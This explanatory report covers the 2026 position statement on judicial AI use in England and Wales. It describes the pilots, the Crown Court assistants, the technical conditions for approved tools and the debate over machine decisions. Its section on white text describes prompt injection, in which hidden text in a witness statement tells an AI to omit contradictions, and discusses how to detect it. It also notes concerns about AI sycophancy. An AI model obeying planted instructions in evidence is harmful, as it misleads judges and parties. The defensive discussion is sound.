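# Safeguards and testing requirements for court AI tools in England and Wales, 2026

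## The position statement, who issued it and whom it guides

On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales, which publishes as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, issued a short policy document, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In its central sentence, the judges undertake to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", subject to "strict safeguards and robust testing". The statement covers tools that judges use themselves and tools that others use on their behalf, such as programs that summarise document bundles or transcribe hearings. The use of AI by parties to prepare their cases is a separate matter. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has recommended that witnesses of fact and experts declare such use to the court, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to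 declare AI use" to court* (2026).

Sir Colin Birss issued the statement as lead judge for AI, the senior judge responsible for the judiciary's AI policy, a role he has held since 2023. At the time he was also president of the Business and Property Division, a part of the High Court, and was due to become Master of the Rolls the following month (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). The Master of the Rolls heads civil justice and is the second most senior judge in England and Wales. The previous holder, Sir Geoffrey Vos, had set a retirement date of 31 October (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*). Birss took over at the beginning of November and has kept the AI role. Scottish Legal News gave him both titles on 9 November in *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on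 AI*.

### Language models, hallucinations and pilots

Most of the judiciary's advice on AI concerns large language models. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text until they can predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence. By repeating that prediction, a model can write a letter, a summary or a draft order. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the current edition of its advice to individual judges, explains that a public chatbot's answer is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

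AI models sometimes present false or misleading output as fact, which is known as hallucination. References to decided cases have a very regular form, usually two names, a year, a court and a number, so a model can compose one for a case that never existed. The courts have encountered hallucinations mainly in lawyers' documents. In 2025 a barrister misled the Upper Tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber by citing a Court of Appeal judgment that ChatGPT had made up. The tribunal responded with guidance and a stern warning to the profession, according to EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*. The same chamber later remarked on a considerable increase in fictitious authorities during 2025, according to an explainer on AI in legal matters by Chambers, the legal directory publisher. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent and the judge each have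 a chance to notice, but one invented by the judge's own software could pass into the judgment and stay there until somebody appealed.

The judiciary has so far tested its own tools through pilots, which are limited trials in controlled conditions before wider use. According to a passage of the statement that Rose quotes, these pilots examined how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material, and the lessons shaped the statement.

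### Why the judges do not buy their own tools

Four bodies have a part in any AI tool provided to judges. The judiciary decides cases independently of the government. The Lady Chief Justice leads the judges of the courts, and the Senior President of Tribunals leads those who sit in tribunals, which hear specialist disputes over matters such as immigration, tax and benefits. Civil servants in the Judicial Office help these senior judges run the judiciary. His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is the government agency that runs the courts and supplies much of their technology. It is part of the Ministry of Justice, whose minister, the Lord Chancellor, answers to Parliament for the courts' funding.

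Judges do not pay for the tools they use. Under the Courts Act 2003, the Lord Chancellor must ensure that an efficient and effective system supports the business of the courts. A judge may spend the day working on a laptop, a case system and a recording service that officials chose. Under the judges' guidance, when clerks or assistants use AI for a judge on a laptop from HMCTS or the ministry, the judge should therefore make sure that an HMCTS service manager has approved the use.

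Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reported that David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, announced AI tools for judges in June 2026 to tackle record backlogs. The Ministry of Justice will test AI that analyses case material, conducts legal research and identifies cases that are ready for trial in the Crown Court, which handles the more serious criminal cases, according to Scottish Legal News's *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The judges' own guidance does not recommend AI for legal research, so the ministry and the judges started with different views of what the technology is good for.

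Ministers nonetheless leave the rules on AI use to the judges. Sackman (2025), a justice minister, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*, that the judiciary "are constitutionally independent" and have their own procedures and policies on AI. A month later, ministers were asked about safeguards for judicial independence, accuracy and transparency. In an answer with the same title, Levitt (2025) again referred to the judiciary's own procedures and its published guidance.

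The position statement is written for the people who raise product testing and data storage with HMCTS and the ministry on judges' behalf. A judge can decide how carefully to check a summary against the documents, but has no practical means of testing a supplier's product before it arrives or negotiating where the supplier stores the data. Guidance to individual judges would therefore not be enough.

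### Purpose and scope

Three paragraphs set out the purpose. The first describes AI as "potentially transformative" for justice and contains a promise of a "cautious but positive" approach, along with the undertaking on decisions, safeguards and testing. The second sets conditions for any judicial use of AI: it must serve the administration of justice, protect judicial independence and maintain public confidence. These conditions apply however well a tool performs. Software that summarised perfectly but gave a government department some influence over what a judge read first would still have to meet the independence condition.

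According to its third paragraph, the statement covers what the senior judges expect of anyone who adopts, oversees or reviews an AI tool "used by or on behalf of the judiciary", and the safeguards that apply to such a tool. The words "on behalf of" matter because clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers handle much of a judge's preparation.

The scope paragraph says the statement is intended for senior judges working with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on AI adoption, particularly on training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency. District judges are not the main audience, but some of the contents apply to them too. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to the text Rose quotes, and may use only tools approved for judicial work. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out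 safeguards for use of AI*, also reported a ban on AI determining the outcome of cases and a central steering group to oversee development, testing and deployment.

The judges say the statement "complements, and does not overlap with" their guidance. The two documents are for different readers, but their content overlaps somewhat. Both require a judge to check what an AI tool produces, and both start from the principle that any use of AI must be consistent with the judges' duty to keep the justice system sound.

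### The guidance to individual judges, 2023 to 2025

The judicial AI guidance is almost three years older than the position statement. It applies to all judicial office holders under the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals, including judges, magistrates and tribunal members, and to their support staff. A group of judges from across the jurisdictions produced the first version, which the senior judiciary presented as the first step in a planned series of work, according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*.

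That version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (12 December 2023), established the basic advice that judges should put nothing confidential into a public chatbot, check any information before relying on it, watch for bias, and accept personal responsibility for whatever goes out in their name. No AI tool designed for the courts was available yet, so judges were to assume that any AI tool could make public anything typed into it.

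The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's second edition, dated 14 April 2025, applied that warning only to public tools. The change coincided with the arrival of Copilot Chat, a Microsoft assistant on judges' own devices. The second edition also expanded the glossary from six terms to thirteen, including "hallucination". It advised judges to tell litigants who appear to have used a chatbot that they are responsible for what they put to the court.

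The October 2025 edition added an instruction that judges must always read the underlying documents. It also has fuller warnings about hallucination, including that a tool may invent the sources it cites, and a new warning about "white text", which a computer can read but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could use it to hide instructions to an AI tool inside a document. The section on Copilot Chat was removed, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in its commentary *Judicial AI guidance updated*, could offer no reason for the removal. One sentence is the same in all three editions: "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment dates from December 2023, and the chatbots available in October 2025 were very different.

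Sources give two dates for the last edition. The copy on the judiciary's website has 8 October 2025 on its cover. EIN reproduced the same guidance with a cover dated 31 October and reported that the judiciary had issued it that day, and Hogan Lovells also gives 31 October. The judges probably settled the text on the earlier date and released it on the later one. The judiciary's announcement page, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), is unreliable on the date because its heading refers to October 2025 but its text describes the April edition, including Copilot Chat.

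### Legal status

The position statement is policy and ranks well below legislation. Parliament makes statutes, and the courts must apply them. Practice directions rank below statutes but still have formal force. The Lady Chief Justice, or a judge she nominates, makes them to supplement the rules of court, usually with the Lord Chancellor's approval. A party who ignores one risks consequences in the case, such as an order to pay costs.

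Courts elsewhere, including the Caribbean Court of Justice, have used practice directions for AI. The Caribbean direction covers generative AI in the court's proceedings, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* lists it alongside the English guidance. Court users do not have to disclose AI use in every case, but if the court asks, they should disclose it and explain how they checked the output. In England and Wales, the move towards formal requirements has also begun with the people who appear before the courts. According to Chambers, the claim form now requires the legal representative to provide a confirmation backed by a statement of truth, in response to the fictitious authorities in immigration cases.

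The position statement has no backing of that kind. The judges published it among their guidance and resources, called its contents "expectations", and addressed it to colleagues who deal with officials. It uses the word "must", and senior judges can press for compliance because they lead the other judges, oversee training, and have a say in which tools are approved. A judge who ignored it would have a problem with the leadership of the judiciary. The general law of appeals and fair hearings would determine whether the losing party in that judge's case had a remedy.

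The guidance to individual judges has much the same standing. It is advice from senior judges, though parts of it restate duties that judges already have, such as responsibility for their own judgments.

If the judiciary wants to turn some of this policy into rules, Birss is now well placed to start. As Master of the Rolls, he chairs the Civil Justice Council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for the County Court, the High Court and the civil side of the Court of Appeal (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*). Those rules would apply only to civil cases, and the criminal and family courts have their own rule committees.

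## What AI may and may not be used for in judicial work

The position statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News. Assessing evidence means deciding which witnesses and documents to believe and how much weight to give them. Judges exercise discretion when the law leaves a choice to them, such as whether to postpone a hearing or which side should pay the legal costs.

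The ban on using AI to determine outcomes also covers weighing the evidence and working out the reasons, so the judge must do all three. A ban covering only outcomes would achieve little, because a decision written entirely by a model would still formally be the judge's once the judge signed it.

"Displace" is fairly permissive, since a tool can contribute to an assessment of the evidence without displacing it. Some courts elsewhere are stricter. In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court, in western India, prohibited judges and court staff from using AI to draft orders or judgments. It also barred AI from evaluating evidence or influencing findings of fact or law, even if a judge later reviews the output, according to LatestLaws' *'AI is No Shield for Judicial Errors'* (2026).

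### What the pilots covered

The judiciary's pilots began with lower-risk uses, which Rose lists as summarisation, transcription, redaction, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, document analysis, and administrative or leadership tasks.

A clerk or judicial assistant might otherwise do many of these jobs. A chronology is a dated list of the events in a case, drawn from the documents. Redaction removes names and other details that the court must keep private. Writing in accessible language could mean rewording an order so that a litigant without a lawyer can follow it. Document analysis is the vaguest item on the list. It might only mean finding every invoice in a large file, but it could also include pointing out where two witnesses contradict each other, which comes close to assessing their evidence.

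Birss described one kind of redaction to the City of London Law Society in April 2026. A judge prepares a reserved judgment (one given some time after the hearing) in the normal way. An AI tool then suggests details to remove from the published version, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Some judges said the tool had identified combinations of details that might reveal who somebody was, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). In a family case, such a combination might be a parent's unusual job, a small village and a child's illness. This use carries little risk of influencing the decision, because the judge has already made it.

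Piloting a use does not approve it for general use. A tool can prove inadequate in a pilot, and the central steering group must assess new uses as well as new products before they go ahead. By April 2026 all judges had access to a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, and the judiciary had a second system based on in-house development by HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice. The list of pilots does not establish that a judge may use Copilot to build a chronology from a trial bundle. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports which of the seven uses have moved beyond the pilot stage.

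In a one-page summary of its AI plans, HMCTS (2026) says it is exploring four uses: transcription support, case summarisation, anonymisation and "AI search". It promises that AI will not replace judicial decisions. Search is not among the seven uses that Rose lists, although document analysis may include it.

### The guidance's lists of tasks

The October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gives two short lists of examples, one of potentially useful tasks and one of tasks that it does not recommend. Both lists are advice about what the technology does well. The table shows them alongside the pilots.

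| Task | Among the seven piloted uses? | October 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising text | Yes | Potentially useful, with care over accuracy |
| Transcription | Yes | Potentially useful for meetings |
| Administration | Yes | Potentially useful for emails and memoranda |
| Redaction | Yes | On neither list |
| Accessible language | Yes | On neither list |
| Chronologies | Yes | On neither list |
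| Document analysis | Yes | On neither list |
| Presentations | No | Potentially useful, for example to suggest topics |
| Legal research | No | Not recommended for finding new information |
| Legal analysis | No | Not recommended |

The pilots have therefore gone well beyond the tasks that the judges called useful a year earlier. Transcription mistakes also matter much more in a trial than in a meeting, since an error in the record of a witness's evidence could affect an appeal.

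The guidance discourages using AI for research because a judge who asks about an unfamiliar area of law cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is right. AI may still help a judge to recall something familiar, such as the name of a leading case, provided the judge then checks an authoritative source. The guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly, an objection that may not apply to the secure tools now on judges' devices. The position statement's ban on displacing judicial reasoning would apply even to a model that reasoned better than most judges, because the decision has to remain the judge's responsibility.

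### Supporting or deciding: three examples

Whether a tool has supported a decision or made part of it depends largely on what the judge does with the output. Three invented cases show why the two are hard to tell apart.

**A summary that omits a disputed fact.** A warehouse worker tells an employment tribunal that her employer dismissed her for complaining about safety. She says she first complained by phone in March. Her manager denies that the call took place and says he began to criticise her work later that month for other reasons. Both sides accept that she emailed about safety in April. An AI summary of the 400-page bundle states that she raised safety concerns by email in April. A judge who checks that sentence against the email will find it accurate, but the summary leaves out the disputed March call. The case may depend on that call, because if she first complained in April, her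 complaint cannot have caused criticism that began in March.

A judge who relies on the summary instead of reading the witness statements has left part of the assessment of evidence to the tool, probably without realising it. The guidance addresses this danger by telling judges always to read the underlying documents. A judge who does so will find the dispute and decide whom to believe, but the summary will then have served only as an introduction to the file, which limits how much time it can save.

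An AI chronology can present one party's disputed date as fact. A person who suffers an injury or illness through someone else's fault usually has three years to sue, and the period can run from the date they learned key facts, including the likely cause. Suppose a man with a lung disease starts a claim in May 2023. He says he learned in June 2021 that his work had caused the disease, but his former employer says a doctor told him in February 2020. The claim is in time if he is right and three months late if the employer is, although the court can still let a late claim proceed. A chronology with the entry "February 2020: claimant learns that illness is work-related" would therefore adopt the employer's case on the central question.

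Barristers' chronologies can also favour one side, but the judge knows who wrote them, whereas a chronology produced by the court's own software looks neutral. Better design can solve much of this problem if each entry cites its source document and, where the parties disagree on a date, shows both dates and which party relies on each. The judge can then see the dispute, but still has to resolve it.

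A judge hears a boundary dispute between neighbours, decides that the claimant should win and asks an AI tool to write the reasons. This complies with the ban on AI determining the outcome, because the judge has already done so, but the reasoning would still come from the model. Judges sometimes discover while writing that their first conclusion does not hold up, and a judge who delegates the writing may lose that check.

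A language model could also write fluent reasons in favour of either neighbour. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, lists "AI sycophancy" among his concerns about the technology, and also mentions how readily a chatbot changes or withdraws a confident answer when a user challenges it. Vos (2026) set out Bell's list in an August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, before explaining where he disagreed with Bell.

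The position is different if the judge has already written down the findings, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, and the tool only improves the wording. That is close to writing in accessible language, which the judges have piloted. A sensible test would be whether the draft contains any reason the judge had not already reached. The Gujarat ban on drafting judgments with AI makes this test unnecessary, but it also rules out help with wording.

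### The Crown Court assistants

The AI assistants announced in June 2026 raise the same questions in serious criminal cases. Officials at the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for trialling the assistants, describe them as digital paralegals that will help summarise documents, research precedents and manage case files. Ministers believe they could save thousands of hours of preparation. Scottish Legal News reported that the ministry has promised to test them in "highly controlled" environments before any wider rollout and says AI will play no role in judicial decision-making.

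The trial was still a plan when the ministry announced it, and it is unclear how far it has progressed since. Ministers have continued to press for AI in the courts. In September Sackman said that the government could not allow a two-tier system, with City law firms at the cutting edge of AI and the courts "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). Since October the position statement, including its rule that judges may use only approved products, has applied to the assistants as it does to any other tool for judges.

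The first function, analysing case material, has the same weakness as the summary in the employment case. A jury decides the verdict in most Crown Court trials, so software used by the judge cannot determine it directly. But the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, sums up the case to them and passes sentence after a conviction. If an AI analysis omitted part of the defence and the judge relied on it for the summing-up, the omission could reach the jury.

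Deciding when a court will hear a case is a judicial function in England and Wales and involves discretion, even though identifying which cases are ready for trial looks more like administration. Identifying them could mean checking whether both sides have served their evidence and whether the witnesses are available. If software wrongly marked a case as unready, the defendant might spend longer in prison waiting for trial. A judge could correct the mistake more easily if the software showed which requirement it had treated as missing.

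Legal research fits the guidance least well, because the guidance advises against using AI to find law that a judge cannot verify independently. It also warns that language models' answers about the law are often based heavily on American and historic material. An assistant could still comply with this advice if it searched a maintained database of English case law and linked to every judgment it cited, so that the judge could verify each one. A general-purpose model answering from its training data would be much harder to reconcile with the guidance.

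Vos is closer to the ministry here. In Sydney he listed basic legal research among the things that language models do well, and said that it gave lawyers "a significant head start". He thought there was probably no rule-of-law problem with judges using Harvey or Legora, two commercial AI products for lawyers, to help with research. But he added that such programs can also answer the ultimate question in a dispute. A judge could ask an assistant for the leading cases on hearsay (second-hand evidence) and, seconds later, ask it whether a particular statement is admissible. The second request goes beyond research because it asks the tool to do the reasoning.

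Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, responded to the announcement by asking for clear guidance on how to use AI safely. He wanted AI to aid judges and qualified lawyers, not replace them. The position statement provides some of that guidance, but the judges have not updated their advice on research since the ministry announced its plans.

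### Where the line should lie

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts AI as a way to manage large quantities of material, particularly in complex fraud cases, but thinks it should never replace human judges. He argues that judging involves more than analytical logic, because "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important", and that AI cannot empathise with people. He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reported these arguments in June 2026 from his article in *The Daily Telegraph*.

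The argument from empathy is strongest where a judge has to assess a person, such as when sentencing or deciding where a child should live, and weaker where the task is mainly calculation. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture given in Edinburgh in April, cited a French report from Le Club des Juristes that recommended considering algorithmic systems for compensation claims. On this view, a model with access to every relevant recent award could calculate personal injury damages largely mechanically. Sumption could reply that the award also depends on how the injury has changed the claimant's life, which previous cases can only partly show.

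Sumption's empathy argument also affects the permitted uses. He wants people to check AI-generated material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy. A summary of a victim's statement might get every fact right and still give the judge little sense of what the victim went through.

Vos disagrees with Sumption about public acceptance. In Sydney he said that people already accept some machine-made decisions, such as those of eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. In Edinburgh he said that younger people do not share older lawyers' hostility to machine justice. He cited no survey for this, and Sumption's view, as reported, is also a prediction. The eBay comparison is limited because an unhappy buyer can still go to court. Vos recognised this difference in Edinburgh, where he said that a government may use AI to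 set somebody's pension, but that a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge it.

Vos is enthusiastic about AI and thinks judges and lawyers have no choice but to embrace it. But he also thinks courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who have not given fully informed consent. At the Old Bailey in February, he said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

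Vos's legal argument starts from article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 applies in the United Kingdom. Article 6 guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos believes that an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some people disagree. Even if an AI could be one, he argues, the right to a human judicial decision is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it. Two parties to a personal injury claim in the English courts therefore could not simply agree to let an AI assess the damages.

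Parties have more freedom in arbitration, where they choose a private decision-maker. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an AI arbitrator for low-value, two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to this, although the losing side might later argue that enforcing the award would be contrary to public policy.

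Consent may prove a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Vos told his Edinburgh audience that economics would inevitably lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. Parties would have to agree at first, but he expected their acceptance to become automatic quite quickly because the machine would be so much faster and cheaper. A litigant who must choose between an answer in minutes and a hearing in two years has little choice, especially if they need the money urgently. Vos also expects particular pressure on courts with large backlogs, which the Crown Court has. He says Parliament should legislate only after a careful debate, and he raises the possibility of keeping a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

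Vos finds it hardest to separate machine-made decisions from machine-assisted ones. An AI can give a judge advice much faster than the judge can check it. If a judge had 1,000 recommended decisions to review, Vos thinks, pressure of time and money would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. He doubts that common law courts will soon ask AI to advise on outcomes, but considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that some judges will be tempted to use language models outside the guidance. He notes that the European Union's AI Act, which does not govern the English courts, requires effective human oversight of AI in justice systems but does not forbid machines from advising judges.

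This is a serious difficulty for the position statement, which depends on the same distinction. A judge who approves recommendations without studying them complies only formally with the ban on AI determining outcomes. Workload matters as much as the rule, because a judge has time to think about one AI-assisted decision a day but probably not fifty.

Birss's own practice suggests a partial answer. He told the City of London Law Society that he uses AI to look for inconsistencies in his draft judgments. He does not always agree with the results, but he has clarified some wording because of them. As with anonymisation, the judge uses AI after working through the case, so he can test each suggestion against his own view. Judges could adopt that order of work more widely, for example by noting the disputed issues from the parties' written cases before opening an AI summary. It would not help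 with every use, because much of the time saved by AI summaries and document analysis would come from using them before forming a view.

Vos said in Sydney that the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts is trying to draw up principles on the acceptable use of AI to make decisions or assist with them. Its project covers commercial and arbitration cases, where parties are more likely to have lawyers and be able to give meaningful consent. Criminal and family judges will need their own principles.

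## Technical conditions an approved tool must meet

An approved tool must have UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access, according to Rose. These conditions limit where information can travel. They do not affect the accuracy of the tool's answers, so a tool could meet all three and still summarise a witness statement badly.

### A confidential report in a public chatbot

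Suppose a family judge pastes a psychologist's report on a child into the free version of a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The text travels over an encrypted connection to the developer's servers, quite possibly in the United States. The developer usually keeps the report and the summary in the account's chat history. Its staff or contractors may read some conversations to look for misuse of the service or check quality. Depending on the settings, the developer may also use the text to train later models.

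In his April speech to the City of London Law Society, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Birss gave two reasons for keeping court data out of such systems. Entering the data could break data protection law, and the system might learn from it.

The October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. This is too simple, because a chatbot does not normally pass one user's text to another. A document entered into a chatbot could reach strangers if the developer trained a later model on it and that model reproduced a passage. This is unlikely for any single document, but possible.

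An update to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) disputed the warning, relying on an answer from the chatbot Claude that the major providers do not train on conversations by default. That was wrong about the consumer version of ChatGPT, where conversations were at the time used for training unless the user opted out. The update suggested no way to check the answer except asking another chatbot, though the providers' terms would have settled the point.

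In a November 2025 decision that Birss quoted, the Upper Tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. Hogan Lovells thinks it may be too absolute to say that any use of a public chatbot destroys confidentiality, since developers may use what people type for limited purposes but do not publish it. The firm argues that the answer should depend on the tool's contract and technical design, whatever the tool is called. Birss accepted that there may be more to say about the facts, but said that nobody can assume confidentiality. That doubt is enough reason for a judge not to upload a document such as a child's psychological report to a public chatbot.

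### UK data residency

Data residency is the country where a provider stores its customer's data. Under this condition, the psychologist's report and the record of the conversation would stay in UK data centres. This keeps them within reach of the UK courts and avoids the legal restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

On a narrow reading, "residency" requires only that data be stored in the UK, and a provider can store data in one country and process it in another. Microsoft has explained in its documentation for the business version of Copilot that requests normally go to nearby data centres but can go to other regions when demand is high. In November 2025 the company announced an option to keep processing within the customer's country in normal operation, and said that UK customers would have it by the end of the year. Birss and Sackman have both described the judges' Copilot as secure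 without saying whether it uses this option.

Under the CLOUD Act, a US statute of 2018, American authorities can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the company stores it abroad. The location of a data centre therefore does not settle who can demand the data. American authorities are unlikely to want the papers in an English custody dispute, but they might be more interested in a commercial fraud case involving someone under investigation in New York.

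### Enterprise data protection

Enterprise data protection is Microsoft's name for a set of commitments to organisations that use Copilot. Microsoft promises in its documentation to treat what users type and the answers they receive on much the same terms as the organisation's emails and files. It acts as a data processor, which means it may use the data only on the customer's instructions. It encrypts the data, keeps each customer's material in a separate, closed area of its cloud called a tenant, and does not use the conversations to train the underlying models.

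The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, uses Copilot itself. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot phase* states that the ICO's data stays in its own tenant in the UK and does not train Microsoft's models. A public body can therefore get much of what the first two conditions require from a standard commercial product. Tools from other suppliers are harder to assess, because officials must decide which promises give the same protection.

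These commitments protect court data from outsiders and from the supplier, but protect it less against mistakes inside the organisation. Copilot Chat works mainly on what the user types or uploads. The fuller product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can also search the user's emails and files. Sackman told Parliament that the Judicial Office bought 300 licences for it in July 2025 for leadership judges, ranging from the Lady Chief Justice to the judges in charge of individual court centres. Birss, who has one, says he no longer needs to search old emails by keyword.

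According to Microsoft, the fuller product shows users only material they already have permission to open. But organisations often accidentally set those permissions too widely. A note about a colleague's illness might sit unnoticed in a shared folder for years, then appear in Copilot's answer when a judge asks about absences.

Keeping sensitive systems outside the tenant reduces this danger. NHS England's impact assessment for Copilot treats patient information systems as out of scope because Copilot runs within the tenant for the health service's office software. Courts could separate their case files in the same way, though judges would have to upload each document they wanted to use.

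### Disabled web access

A chatbot with web access turns a question into search terms, sends them to a search engine and uses the results to help write its answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot sends a short query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, under different terms of use from the rest of the conversation. Microsoft removes details that identify the user, but the query can still reveal who a case is about. If a judge asked whether a child's rare illness was hereditary, the query might combine the illness with the name of the family's village.

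Disabling web access prevents that leak. It also keeps unvetted material out of the answer. The parties should have a chance to respond to anything that may influence the decision, and if Copilot added a newspaper report about the father to its summary, he would have no opportunity to correct it.

The drawback is that the tool cannot look up current law and must answer from its training data and any documents the judge supplies. The Renters' Rights Act 2025, for example, abolishes "no-fault" evictions by private landlords in England. A model trained on material from before the Act could describe the old procedure as if it still applied. The judge could upload the new Act, but would first have to know that the law had changed.

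A part-time judge, quoted anonymously in Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, called the secure version "not very adept" and worse than the big commercial models at finding sources of law. The judge thought this was probably because of restrictions on the information it can reach. This is one judge's comment and the explanation is a guess, but it fits a tool that cannot search the web. The same judge has found AI useful for feedback on the tone and readability of published judgments. Neither that task nor Birss's search for inconsistencies in his drafts requires current law.

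Research is harder to support without web access, but the Ministry of Justice could keep its planned Crown Court assistants current by putting a regularly updated copy of English case law inside the secure system. It is less clear whether a live connection to an outside legal database would be acceptable, because neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports a definition of "web access".

### The same report in an approved tool

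The family judge signs in to eJudiciary, the judges' secure account system, and uploads the psychologist's report to a tool that meets all three conditions. The text goes into the judiciary's tenant. The model summarises it without sending any search terms to the web. The supplier stores the conversation in the UK and does not train its models on the report.

The judge can reopen the conversation later. Administrators with special rights may also be able to retrieve it, for example for an audit. Under Microsoft's terms, its staff do not routinely review Copilot conversations for abuse, though they may do so for some of its other AI services.

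As reported, none of the three conditions limits how long the record is kept. Microsoft lets its customers choose the period. Keeping the record would help trace an error found on appeal, but it would also leave another copy of a sensitive report outside the case file.

The administrators' access also raises a question of judicial independence. A judge hearing a prisoner's claim against the Ministry of Justice might type a tentative first view into a system that the ministry helped to provide. The ministry's staff should not be able to read it, even if the data never leaves the UK or reaches a supplier's training set. Scottish Legal News reports that the position statement requires any use of AI to protect confidentiality and judicial independence, among other things, so letting officials read the judge's notes would be hard to justify.

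### White text and hidden instructions

A document can still manipulate a tool that meets all three conditions. When a judge asks for a summary, the tool gives the model the judge's request and the document's contents together, and the model cannot reliably tell the judge's instructions from instructions planted in the evidence. For example, an employer's witness statement might contain an instruction, in white text invisible to a human reader, for any AI system to leave out the parts where the witness contradicts himself.

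Disabling web access stops the tool from picking up hidden instructions from web pages and makes an instruction to send information to an outside address much harder to carry out. But it does not keep out the hidden sentence in the employer's witness statement, because the statement arrives through the court's own filing system and the judge uploads it on purpose.

The guidance addresses this by stressing that judges are personally responsible for anything they produce. Reading the witness statement helps only indirectly. The hidden sentence is not visible on the page, so the judge has to notice that the summary omits obvious contradictions in the original.

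Technical checks could catch some of these attempts earlier. Software can compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on an image of each page and flag any difference. The court could instead convert every page to an image and extract only the visible words, though this would introduce some recognition errors. Neither method would stop an instruction written in ordinary black type, which a person could see but might never read on page 312 of a bundle.

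### Copilot on judges' devices

When the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary announced the April 2025 guidance, it said Microsoft had included Copilot Chat in a conventional update on all judicial devices. Judges could open it in the Edge browser or the Microsoft 365 Copilot application. The guidance said that Copilot Chat provided enterprise data protection and that judges' data was secure while they were signed in to eJudiciary. It did not mention UK residency or disabled web access, so it is uncertain whether the version judges first received met all three of today's conditions.

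The October 2025 guidance dropped its section on Copilot Chat, but judges kept the product. Sackman confirmed the following month that they had secure versions of Copilot.

The judges have not publicly explained the deletion, but they may have wanted guidance that named no particular product. The same edition dropped advice to use a paid subscription where a judge had one, and told judges to make sure a tool was secure before using it. The new advice was sounder but hard to follow, since few judges can inspect a supplier's data centres or contracts. The requirement to use only approved tools passes most of that checking to the central steering group and the officials who advise it.

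Little is public about how the current version works, and even less about the judges' second, in-house system. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, warned in *AI and justice* in July 2026 that deployment was outpacing independent evidence of its effects on the people the justice system serves.

### Data protection law and the courts

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 apply to courts, but with large exceptions. A court must still have a lawful basis for using personal data, keep the data secure and have a proper contract with any company that processes it on the court's behalf. A separate part of the Act covers processing for law enforcement, including criminal prosecutions.

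The main exceptions protect judicial work. Under Schedule 2 to the Act, people lose most of their usual rights over personal data that a judge or court processes in a judicial capacity, including the rights to receive a copy and to have it corrected or erased. The child's mother therefore could not use a data protection request to obtain the AI summary of the psychologist's report.

Section 117 of the Act also prevents the ICO from supervising judges and courts when they act judicially. Otherwise a regulator outside the judiciary could investigate how a judge had handled the evidence in a case. The senior judiciary has set up the Judicial Data Protection Panel to oversee the processing of personal data in this judicial work and consider complaints. This protects judicial independence, but it also means that judges supervise other judges' compliance.

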